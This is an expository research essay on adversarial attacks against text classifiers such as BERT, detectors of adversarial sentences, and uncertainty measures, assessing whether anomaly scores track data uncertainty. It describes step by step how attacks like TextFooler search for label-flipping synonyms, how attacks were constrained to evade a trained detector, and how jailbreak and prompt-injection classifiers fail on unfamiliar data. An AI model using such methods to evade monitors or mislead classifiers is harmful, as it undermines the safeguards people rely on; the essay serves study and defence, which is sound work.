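# Adversarial text as out-of-distribution data, and whether its degree of anomaly is linked to data uncertainty

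## Adversarial sentences, distributions of text and two kinds of uncertainty

An adversarial sentence is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a language model give a wrong or unwanted output, but that people should still read as before. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, suggested that such sentences are a kind of out-of-distribution data, noise that lies outside the distribution of benign (unaltered) text. They added that a sentence's degree of anomaly may be related to data uncertainty, the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from the input rather than from gaps in what the model has learned.

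They make the suggestion in three sentences about future work and ran no experiment on it. Testing it is difficult because text is out of distribution only relative to a chosen body of text, and a model gives no direct measure of data uncertainty.

### How a text attack works

Adversarial inputs first drew attention in image recognition, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words allow nothing of the kind. No word lies a hair's breadth from "happy", and putting "not" in front of it reverses the meaning. An attack on text is therefore usually a search through possible rewordings. Write $F$ for the victim model (the model under attack), $X$ for the original text and $X_{\text{adv}}$ for the altered one. The search succeeds when it finds a text with

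$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, broke 16 published attacks into the same four parts: a goal (usually a changed label), constraints on similarity or grammar, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that picks among them. One of the 16 is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which is designed for cases where the attacker sees only the victim model's output scores. It first ranks the words of a sentence by how far the score for the right label drops when each is deleted. Starting with the most influential word, and skipping words like "the", it collects up to 50 close synonyms, discards those with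 a different part of speech and tries the rest in the sentence. It uses a separate sentence encoder to compare each new version with the one before the swap, and discards versions that differ too much. If any remaining synonyms flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one of these closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the victim model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

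That was enough to lower the accuracy of BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters in this version, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. The search changed about one word in six and used 166 queries per review on average.

Researchers usually classify attacks by the unit changed: a character, a word or token, or a whole sentence. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) still uses this classification. Wang and colleagues show all three types on one film review. The reviewer writes that viewers need not know about music to "appreciate the film's easygoing blend of comedy and romance", and BERT labels the review positive. A character-level attack changes "blend" to "blsend". TextFooler, a word-level attack, produces "acknowledging the film's easygoing mixtures of mockery and ballad". A sentence-level attack paraphrases the whole review as a question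 that begins "Why don't you know about music". BERT labels all three altered versions negative.

Only the first of these clearly meets the definition. Readers will understand "blsend", but "mockery" does not mean "comedy", "ballad" does not mean "romance", and a reader of the second version could reasonably wonder whether the reviewer liked the film. Jin and colleagues report that people who judged samples of TextFooler's output still classified the texts correctly and found the grammar acceptable, but the automatic checks evidently let some poor examples through.

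An attack can also make the victim model confident in the wrong label, not just uncertain. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as 99% positive. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the rating to 100% negative, after rounding.

The same kinds of search are now used against other systems. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes synonym attacks on the ranking models behind search engines, and token swaps that steer the output of large language models. The old edits are now much less effective against large models, though. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that an attack built from typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases misled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B about 0 to 1% of the time, while rewordings tailored to the individual text still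 often succeeded. *JevAdvBench* (2026) likewise reports that classic edits to a single text barely affect Jev, the decision model it tests.

### Distributions of text

A distribution of text gives every possible text a probability, and a text is out of distribution when it is unlikely under the distribution that produced some reference data. This idea is widely accepted, but Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, note that there is little consensus on a formal definition. People count an example as out of distribution because it is rare, comes from another domain, or is adversarial. In their set-up, a detector has a training sample from a distribution $p(x, y)$ of texts and labels, and must decide whether a new text came from $p$, regardless of whether the classifier labels it correctly.

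Their results show how separate. They compared SST-2, a collection of short passages from film reviews, with IMDB, which holds full-length film reviews. As a detector they used a small language model tuned on SST-2, and scored each text by how badly that model predicted its words. The detector told the two collections apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.979. Yet a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on IMDB, falling from 93.8% to 92.0%. They ran the same comparison on two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and RTE, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The AUC was slightly lower, at 0.946, and accuracy fell by 22.6 points. (Part of that fall may come from the labels, since RTE has two and SNLI three.)

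AUC, short for area under the curve, is the standard measure of a detector's performance. For a detector of adversarial sentences, it is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random benign one. If three adversarial sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three benign ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the adversarial sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and a value well below 0.5 means that benign inputs tend to score higher than adversarial ones. Because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is handy for comparing methods but doesn't show how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

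Arora, Huang and He also split the features of a text into semantic features, which correlate with the label (such as "best" or "beautifully" in a review), and background features, which don't (such as length, or "book" in place of "movie"). A text can be unusual in either way. Moving from SST-2 to IMDB mostly changes background features, which is consistent with the small loss of accuracy. TextFooler targets the words that indicate the label, so its edits should affect semantic features more, whereas a typo can make a sentence look strange without changing its meaning.

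For the altered film review, at least three bodies of text could serve as the reference, and they give different answers.

One possible reference distribution is the task's training set. The word "blsend" almost certainly never occurs in a few thousand film reviews, so the sentence is out of distribution, but so are many genuine reviews that contain an unusual word. Another is fluent English. By that standard, the typo and the "mockery and ballad" version both look odd, while a full-length IMDB review looks normal, even though it was very easy to tell from SST-2.

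The third is everything the model read in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, and here the answer gets murky. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the pretraining distribution as a mixture of sources,

$$P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \alpha_j P_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of source $j$. It follows that a text is never much less likely under the mixture than under the source it suits best. If hastily typed forum posts make up 1% of the mixture, a sentence with a typo keeps at least a hundredth of the probability that it has among forum posts, however rare such typos are in published prose. A sentence can thus be very strange for a film-review dataset and fairly ordinary for the model that classifies it.

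In practice, nobody can check this for a commercial model. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the immense size of the training corpora, which makes it hard to say precisely what a model has not seen. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of typos, so that typos are out of distribution for that model by construction.

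They then put typos into MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and gave it to larger models. With one mistyped character in 5% of the words, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 82.10% to 74.85%. Suresh and colleagues call these inputs out of distribution as well, but this is less certain for models trained on much of the web than it was for the TinyStories model. The fall in accuracy isn't enough to decide the question, because the IMDB result showed that strange inputs and errors don't always go together. The fall is also consistent with the experiments of Sultana and colleagues, in which typos failed almost completely as attacks. They used tasks such as spotting spam, where many words point to the same answer, whereas a single word can decide the answer to an exam question.

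The goal or the form of the interaction can shift as well as the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model that looks robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data can still fail under such shifts. Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), finds that large models tolerate mild changes of input but can degrade abruptly under severe ones such as a different language or highly specialised jargon.

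Wang and colleagues write of "the normal distribution of benign data", where "normal" means ordinary, not bell-shaped. Their benign data were the unaltered texts of four benchmark datasets, three of film reviews and one of sentence pairs. Their claim is fairly modest if it concerns only those datasets. It would be much bolder if it covered all pretraining text, but their experiments do not test that broader claim.

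### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, with a coin. A model trained to predict the tosses of a fair coin can never do better than predicting 50/50, however many tosses it sees. If the coin may be bent and the model has seen only two tosses, some of its uncertainty is about how bent the coin is. More tosses would remove that part, which is called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write that aleatoric uncertainty captures noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty captures our ignorance about which model generated the data.

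In text, data uncertainty varies from one sentence to the next. "Not what I expected" could come from a delighted reviewer or a disappointed one, so even a classifier trained on every review ever written should make an uncertain prediction. A review full of cricket slang may be quite clear to a cricket fan but unclear to a classifier whose training data lacked the slang, and more data would help in that case. By the same reasoning, "blsend" should add almost no data uncertainty, because the right label is as clear as before. "Mixtures of mockery and ballad" may well add some, but only because the attack failed to preserve the meaning.

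To put numbers on this, researchers use entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y) \ln p(y).$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one label has all the probability. For two labels, it is highest when each has half the probability, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

One model's output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a prediction of 50/50 looks the same whatever lies behind it. The separation needs several models, all of them plausible given the training data. Let $\omega$ stand for the parameters of one such model and $\bar p$ for the average of all their predictions. Then

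$$\underbrace{H[\bar p(y \mid x)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H[p(y \mid x, \omega)]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; \omega \mid x)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. Expected entropy, the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, is the usual estimate of data uncertainty. Subtracting it from predictive entropy gives mutual information, the usual estimate of model uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much we would learn about which model is right if we knew the true label of $x$, so it is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

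Two models and two labels are enough to see the identity at work (all entropies in nats):

| Model A | Model B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row both models predict 50/50, and all of the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. In the middle row each model assigns probability 0.99 to a different label, so each prediction has an entropy of only $-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$. The average prediction is again 50/50 and the total uncertainty is again 0.693, but 0.637 of it is now model uncertainty. The average prediction alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

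An attacker would want the result in the bottom row, if the 99/1 prediction is wrong. None of these quantities depends on the true label, so two models that confidently make the same mistake score as low as two that are right. Neither data uncertainty nor model uncertainty can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. Smith and Gal conclude that model uncertainty must be low when the average prediction is confident. The "Spotless" review, at 100% negative, has an output entropy of about zero, but that is the output of a single model. The total is also low only if other plausible models make the same mistake.

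Expected entropy also has a weakness as an estimate of data uncertainty. Two models that give 50/50 because neither has learned anything about such sentences get the same score as two that have learned that the sentence is ambiguous. The identity always holds, but how well its terms measure the uncertainties they are named after depends on how well the models fit the data. This is one reason why other measures of data uncertainty exist.

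### Where the several models come from

In principle, the average covers every setting of the parameters, with each setting weighted by its probability given the training data. Nobody can compute that for a neural network, so researchers use a sample of settings.

Dropout offers a way to estimate these quantities with relatively little computation. Many networks are already trained with it. Each training step sets the outputs of a random set of units to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one unit. Dropout is normally switched off after training, but Kendall and Gal leave it on and run the same input through the network $T$ times. Each pass zeroes a different random set of units, so they treat it as the prediction of a slightly different model. The entropy of the averaged prediction estimates the total uncertainty, and the average of the $T$ entropies estimates the expected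 entropy. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of the mutual information.

Researchers can also estimate model uncertainty with an ensemble, which takes more computation than dropout. They train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare the results. Ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one, which is practical for a model the size of BERT but hardly feasible for the largest language models. Smith and Gal still proposed ensembles as an improvement, because in tests on images of handwritten digits they had found gaps where dropout gave wrongly low model uncertainty.

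Both methods require models that output probabilities. If ten models give only a label for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, all ten should predict heads, and their labels won't show any uncertainty. The sampled models also have to differ enough from one another. If they are nearly identical, mutual information is close to zero for every input, including inputs that none of them has learned to handle.

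## A detector's score as the degree of anomaly

Wang and colleagues (2022) use the output of one classifier as the degree of anomaly. Both that classifier and their main victim model are versions of BERT and are very small by today's standards.

Most defences against text attacks treated every input alike, and so lost some accuracy on benign text. Wang and colleagues built the classifier to pick out adversarial sentences, so that they could apply their defence, which replaces random words with synonyms, only to those. With this method, BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 16.9% to 66.2% on MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, while its accuracy on benign sentences hardly changed.

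### How the detector works

The detector is BERT with one extra layer. BERT turns a sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word and one for a special marker at the front. The marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole sentence. The extra layer converts it into two probabilities that add up to 1, one for "benign" and one for "adversarial". The degree of anomaly is the probability of "adversarial":

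$$\mathrm{Degree}(X) = P(\text{adversarial} \mid X).$$

The detector's benign training examples came from the training sets of MR, SST-2, IMDB and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs drawn from sources such as fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. Its adversarial examples came from four attacks on the same texts. DeepWordBug makes typos by replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping characters. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. BertAttack hides a word and replaces it with one BERT predicts for the gap, which should suit the context better. SCPN paraphrases the whole sentence into a different grammatical form.

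Wang and colleagues first trained a separate detector for each attack on each dataset, with accuracies between 84.3% and 98.1%. They then pooled all the examples to train one general detector, whose output they call the degree of anomaly. Pooling usually improved accuracy. For TextFooler, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.4% on SST-2 but fell from 93.0% to 90.1% on IMDB.

They tested the general detector on three further attacks that it had not been trained on. TextBugger alters characters, Alzantot swaps words, and the third attack generates whole sentences with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Each test used 500 adversarial and 500 benign texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by recall, the share of adversarial texts that the detector caught.

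| Attack | Level | In training | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | character | yes | 98.9 (98.1) | 97.5 (98.4) | 96.1 (93.9) | 92.2 (97.8) |
| TextBugger | character | no | 96.0 (92.4) | 95.6 (92.4) | 93.2 (87.9) | 89.1 (91.6) |
| TextFooler | word | yes | 88.8 (81.8) | 90.4 (89.6) | 90.1 (83.2) | 87.3 (88.0) |
| BertAttack | word | yes | 86.2 (75.3) | 89.4 (83.6) | 91.6 (86.7) | 87.1 (87.6) |
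| Alzantot | word | no | 87.8 (79.8) | 86.5 (76.2) | 83.7 (70.9) | 86.4 (86.2) |
| SCPN | sentence | yes | 95.0 (94.3) | 95.0 (98.3) | – | 90.0 (93.6) |
| GAN | sentence | no | 89.9 (83.9) | 89.2 (86.7) | – | 85.4 (84.2) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector performs consistently well whether or not an attack was in the training data. The accuracies mostly support this, since none is below 83.7%, but recall varies more. The detector missed nearly three in ten of Alzantot's altered IMDB reviews and about a quarter of its altered SST-2 texts. Unfamiliarity with the attack can't fully explain these misses, because on MR the detector caught more of Alzantot's output than of BertAttack's, which it had trained on.

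The published precision and recall imply that the detector also wrongly flagged about 67 of the 500 benign MNLI texts, or 13%. One possible reason is that MNLI includes transcribed speech, which is full of broken sentences, but this is a guess. A 13% false-positive rate is tolerable in a test where half of the inputs are adversarial. But if only one input in a hundred came from TextFooler, about 6% of the flagged texts would be adversarial.

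Detectors learn to recognize typos much more easily than word swaps. Wang and colleagues varied the number of adversarial examples in training, always adding an equal number of benign ones. For DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 95.0% within the first 100 adversarial examples. For TextFooler, which swaps words, it rose only from 67.0% to 74.6% over the same range and kept rising markedly until about 4,000. They suggest that typos are easy to detect because they produce strings outside the vocabulary, whereas word swaps show up in grammar and meaning. If so, a single score covers at least two different kinds of anomaly.

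### Attacks that must keep the score low

Wang and colleagues next required the attacks to produce altered text with a degree of anomaly below 0.5. The exact threshold hardly matters, because nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1. The table shows the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded without and with this requirement.

| Dataset | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
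| MR | 82.3 → 8.9 | 80.4 → 39.8 | 84.7 → 15.4 |
| SST-2 | 78.6 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 35.9 | 87.3 → 11.7 |
| IMDB | 74.5 → 28.6 | 86.6 → 41.9 | 87.4 → 18.2 |
| MNLI | 76.8 → 33.5 | 86.5 → 45.4 | 89.8 → 20.5 |

They repeated the experiment on MR with two other victim models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and attack success fell by similar amounts. They take this as evidence that such models are more robust than earlier work claimed, because most of the successful attacks had relied on unnatural text.

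One example shows what the rule adds. The original review says that "Raimi and his team couldn't have done any better" in bringing Spider-Man to the screen, and the attack changes "better" to "best". This change easily meets the other limits. The similarity score is 85.2%, and the minimum was 40%. The attack changed 4.8% of the words, and the maximum was 20%. An automatic grammar checker found no new errors. The degree of anomaly, however, is 97.6%. The detector is plainly right and the grammar checker wrong, since no fluent writer would write "any best".

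The experiment is weaker evidence about naturalness in general than it appears, because all three attacks had supplied training examples for the detector. The detector had learned to recognise the typos that DeepWordBug makes, and the new rule then stopped DeepWordBug from using whatever the detector recognised, so the design nearly guaranteed a collapse in its success rate. Applying the rule to an attack that was not in the detector's training data, such as Alzantot, would be more informative. TextFooler kept about half of its success on MR, although the detector had caught 81.8% of its ordinary output there, so its search must often have found another wording that scored low.

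Human judgments offer a check that doesn't depend on a trained detector. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, against 21.43% of the originals. The rate for adversarial texts ranged from 46.55% to 68.5%, depending on the attack. People can therefore notice the anomaly as well as trained classifiers can, though less reliably than the detector's recall figures would suggest.

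### What the score estimates

Even if a classifier can tell adversarial sentences from benign ones, the adversarial ones need not lie outside the benign distribution, as the mathematics of such a classifier shows.

Let $p_{\text{benign}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{adv}}(x)$ be the probabilities of a text $x$ among the benign and the adversarial training examples, and let $\pi$ be the share of examples that are adversarial. Training pushes the detector's output $q$ for that text towards the value that minimises the expected loss,

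$$-\pi\, p_{\text{adv}}(x) \ln q \;-\; (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{benign}}(x) \ln (1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible output. If the two classes are equally large, so that $\pi = 1/2$, it is

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{adv}}(x)}{p_{\text{adv}}(x) + p_{\text{benign}}(x)}.$$

The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) uses this fact by training a binary classifier and calculating the ratio from its output as $q/(1-q)$, without modeling either distribution. The classes in Wang and colleagues' pooled data may not have been equal in size, because four attacks can produce up to four altered versions of each original. That would multiply the odds $q/(1-q)$ by up to four. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that this would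 not change how an ideal detector ranks texts, so the detector's AUC would stay the same.

A text is out of distribution when $p_{\text{benign}}$ is low. The score is high when $p_{\text{adv}}$ is high relative to $p_{\text{benign}}$, which is a different condition. Some invented numbers make the gap visible:

| Text | $p_{\text{benign}}$ | $p_{\text{adv}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence from a film review | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-22}$ | 0.01 |
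| The same sentence with a planted typo | $10^{-26}$ | $10^{-23}$ | 0.999 |
| A sentence from a tax form | $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-42}$ | 0.01 |

The sentence from the tax form is by far the least likely of the three to appear among film reviews, yet it scores the same as the ordinary review. The score measures how closely a text resembles known attacks, and this sentence doesn't resemble anything they produce.

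Bitterwolf and colleagues also work out when the two conditions coincide. They prove, for images, that ranking inputs by $p_{\text{benign}}$ alone is equivalent to using a detector whose second class is uniform noise. The reasoning carries over to texts of limited length. If attackers produced random strings, rather than the lightly edited reviews they actually produce, $p_{\text{adv}}$ would be the same for every string, and the degree of anomaly would measure only how unlikely a text is.

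Still, the inference is not worthless, because attacks start from benign text. Suppose that the originals are a random sample of benign text and that the attack always produces an output. Write $A(x \mid x')$ for the chance that the attack turns the original $x'$ into $x$. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{adv}}(x)}{p_{\text{benign}}(x)} = \sum_{x'} A(x \mid x')\, \frac{p_{\text{benign}}(x')}{p_{\text{benign}}(x)}.$$

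The ratio is large when the attack could have reached $x$ from benign sentences that are much more probable than $x$. If the detector is ideal and the classes are equally common, the "any best" sentence's score of 97.6% corresponds to a ratio of about 41. Because each chance $A$ is at most 1, the sentences from which the attack could have started must together be at least about 41 times as probable as the altered one. A high score from a good detector therefore shows that a text is improbable compared with its possible originals.

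A sentence can be much less probable than its neighbours without being out of distribution. A critic who writes "risible" where most would write "silly" produces such a sentence, with no attack involved. The tax form, by contrast, is far outside the distribution of film reviews, but the attack could not have produced it by altering a more probable text.

This describes an ideal detector, and a real one may behave better or worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to the ideal can be arbitrarily slow and that each method has its own biases. Few training examples in either class resemble a tax form, so the form's actual score would depend on which features BERT had learned to use. If BERT relied on fluency in general, the detector might flag garbled text that no attack had produced, such as the output of a bad scanner. The tests by Wang and colleagues can't show whether it would,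 because all of their benign test sentences came from the same four datasets as the training data.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text*, treat texts from other datasets and adversarial texts as separate problems. Their method first uses the classifier's internal representations to remove texts from other datasets, then uses the classifier's confidence to pick out the adversarial texts among those that remain. They separate the two because a system can try to repair an adversarial sentence but should decline to classify a text unrelated to its task.

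Wang and colleagues propose to collect the adversarial sentences that evade the detector, retrain it on them and repeat the process. This is a sensible way to build a stronger detector, but it also makes clear how much the score depends on known attacks. A single round of retraining could raise a sentence's degree of anomaly from near 0 to near 1, even though the sentence, its data uncertainty and the distribution of benign text all stayed the same. A stable relation between degree of anomaly and data uncertainty would therefore be hard to find.

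### Whether attacks share features

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that training on the output of a few specific attacks "may limit" the detector's "universality", and that differences between attacks do limit its performance. But they argue that the limitation is not so obvious in practice, because attacks at the same level produce similar text. They say that character-level attacks always leave typos and word-level attacks always replace some words with synonyms. A detector trained on one attack of each type should therefore recognise the others.

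They support this with a two-dimensional map of the vectors that the detector computes for 400 benign and 400 adversarial texts from SST-2. The benign texts separate well from the adversarial ones, and the texts from all four attacks lie together. This evidence is weaker than the test results because the vectors come from the layer just before the detector's output, which was trained to separate the two classes, and because the map shows only attacks that supplied training examples.

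Other researchers have tested how well detectors carry over, with mixed results. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes a detector that examines how the victim model's outputs change when words are removed, instead of the text itself. It worked well against attacks outside its training set, and did considerably better against TextFooler than against the attack it was trained on. This supports the view that attacks have something in common, even if only in their effect on the victim model. The detector did worse on short film reviews, where its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell to about 75%. A short review may contain only one or two words that decide its label, and the detector can mistake these for words planted by an attack.

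Yang and Li (2023), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, trained a detector on three word-level attacks and tested it on others. It detected 95.4% of examples from DeepWordBug, a typo attack, on SST-2, and 72.7% on two datasets of news and questions, although it had never trained on a typo attack. Against CLARE, a word-level attack that uses a language model to fit its edits to the context, it detected only 60% to 65% across four datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' reply, because the detector generalised to typos, at least on SST-2, but did badly on an attack at the level it was trained on. Detection seems to depend on how clumsy the edits are. Yang and Li suggest adding examples from CLARE to the training data, which would probably work, as one would expect if the score measures likeness to known attacks.

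Evidence from large language models supports the same conclusion, although the inputs are more varied than altered sentences. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collected 18 datasets of benign prompts, plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that the model processes). Fomin trained simple classifiers to recognise the malicious prompts from the internal activations of four language models. In the usual test, where the test and training prompts come from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

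Results for single datasets show that such a classifier can mistake unfamiliar attacks for benign text and unfamiliar benign text for attacks. When the harmful requests in HarmBench were left out of training, the classifier caught only 42.8% of them. When the benign Enron emails were left out, it flagged 17.4% of them as malicious, compared with 0.8% when training had included other Enron emails.

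The way researchers assemble these collections may cause part of the problem. Eleven of the datasets in Fomin's tests are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin found that a classifier could do this with 96.6% accuracy, but doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop, because disabling 14 of them made almost no difference. The detector of Wang and colleagues is less prone to this problem because each of their datasets supplied both benign texts and altered versions of the same texts, so recognising the dataset would not have revealed the label. The detector could still have learned patterns specific to particular attacks, such as TextFooler's choice of synonyms.

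*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) retrained a classifier based on a close relative of BERT, using additional attacks assembled from templates. On attacks built from templates missing from those additions, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the classifier caught every attack. On a public collection that includes injections written by people, the same classifier caught fewer than half of the attacks. Attacks from a new template are evidently much closer to the training data than attacks written by people. The classifier also learned to associate encoded or split-up text with attacks, because the training data contained no benign prompts in such forms.

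These results are consistent with a moderate version of the claim about shared features. Crude edits, whether typos or ill-fitting synonyms, share features that a detector can learn from a handful of attacks. The case for shared features is much weaker for fluent attacks and text from new sources.

### The suggestion and what came of it

Wang and colleagues suggest the link to uncertainty in the discussion near the end of their 2022 paper, as the last of three directions for future study. They call adversarial sentences "a kind of out-of-distribution data" and write that the degree of anomaly may be related to "quantifying data uncertainty in text", which they plan to investigate. They don't say whether they expect the relation to be positive, how they would measure data uncertainty, or whose uncertainty they mean.

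Data uncertainty here could refer to either of two labels. The victim model predicts whether a review is positive or negative, and the detector predicts whether it is benign or adversarial. A review with ambiguous sentiment leaves a lot of uncertainty about the first label but may leave none about the second. The term probably refers to uncertainty about the victim model's label, since uncertainty about the detector's label is greatest at a score of 0.5 and would be low for the most anomalous sentences.

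No later study appears to have tested the suggestion directly. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) probably come closest in *ADDMU*. They use a score that they call data uncertainty to detect attacks, but they do not relate it to the degree of anomaly.

Two papers from 2026 study closely related questions. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats adversarial and ambiguous inputs within one framework. If an input has several valid readings, the correct prediction is a high-entropy mixture of the answers to each reading. The model should also be uncertain if a small change to the input would greatly alter the output. The framework scores the gap between the output's sensitivity to small changes and the model's predictive entropy. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, so the framework doesn't isolate data uncertainty. It also doesn't use a detector's score.

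*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) presents a method for detecting attacks that add a fluent but misleading ending to a prompt. The method computes the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at each position in the prompt. It raises an alarm when these entropies drift persistently from a baseline taken from the fixed instructions before the user's message. The method connects adversarial text with uncertainty and needs no training on attacks. However, it measures uncertainty about the next word, which can be high even in a perfectly clear sentence.

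A proper test of the suggestion would also benefit from a measure of anomaly that doesn't depend on a chosen set of attacks. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024), in *Oddballness*, propose one. They start from the observation that an improbable event need not be strange. Every deal of cards in bridge is wildly improbable, but some such deal has to occur. In the same way, almost any name is improbable after "I was born in", if the sentence goes on to say that the place is a small village, and none would surprise a reader. After "I was born in New", with "City" to follow, anything except "York" is odd. They define the oddballness of a word with probability $p_i$ as

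$$\xi(p_i) = \sum_j \max(0,\; p_j - p_i),$$

which adds up how far each likelier word exceeds it. If three words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, their oddballness is 0, 0.45 and 0.85. If a hundred words each have a probability of 0.01, the oddballness of every one is 0.

By this measure, "any best" would presumably score high, because "better" is so much likelier in that position, and the measure needs no examples of attacks for training. When many next words are plausible, no choice of word can be very odd, so uncertainty about the next word limits how anomalous it can be. Uncertainty about the label of a whole sentence may not behave the same way. Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness only on grammatical errors, mostly those of language learners. It beat plain probability with every model and in every language they tried. At its best, it slightly outperformed an older system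 trained to detect such errors, but newer trained systems did much better.

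## Evidence from distance, density and perplexity

Methods that learn only from benign text are a better test of whether adversarial sentences are out-of-distribution than a detector trained on attacks. If these methods give adversarial sentences unusual scores, the sentences must differ from benign text in some way that the methods did not learn from examples of attacks.

The idea was applied to other kinds of data before text. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compared batches of adversarial inputs with the training data for classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. A statistical test often detected a difference in distribution with batches of only 50 inputs. But the test could not identify individual adversarial inputs, and a difference between distributions does not show that those inputs are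 out-of-distribution. One-star reviews, for example, differ as a group from reviews in general but still lie within the distribution of reviews. Later methods score each text separately.

### Distance from the surface of ordinary sentences

A model like BERT represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) assume that the vectors of natural sentences lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called a manifold. In the same way, people's homes lie close to a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The off-manifold conjecture, from research on images, is that adversarial inputs lie off this surface.

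Nobody has a formula for the surface, so Nguyen and Luu train a neural network, the generator, to produce points on it. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ and a code $c$ into an artificial sentence vector. They train it against a second network that learns to distinguish artificial vectors from those of real sentences. They include the code so that the surface can consist of several separate pieces, because earlier studies had found that sentence vectors form disjoint clusters.

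To measure a new sentence with vector $t$, an auxiliary network first picks the piece to which the sentence most likely belongs. The method then draws a number of random values of $z$, generates a point from each and keeps the point $\hat t$ that is closest to $t$. The distance from the surface is

$$d(t) = \lVert t - \hat t \rVert_2.$$

Nguyen and Luu computed this distance for IMDB test reviews before and after BertAttack altered them. As a control, they replaced random words with synonyms, changing the same share of words as the attack did on average. With BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the adversarial reviews lay clearly further from the surface than the originals, while the random synonyms barely changed the distances. They present the result as plots and give no AUC, so it is hard to say how reliably the distance would identify an individual adversarial review.

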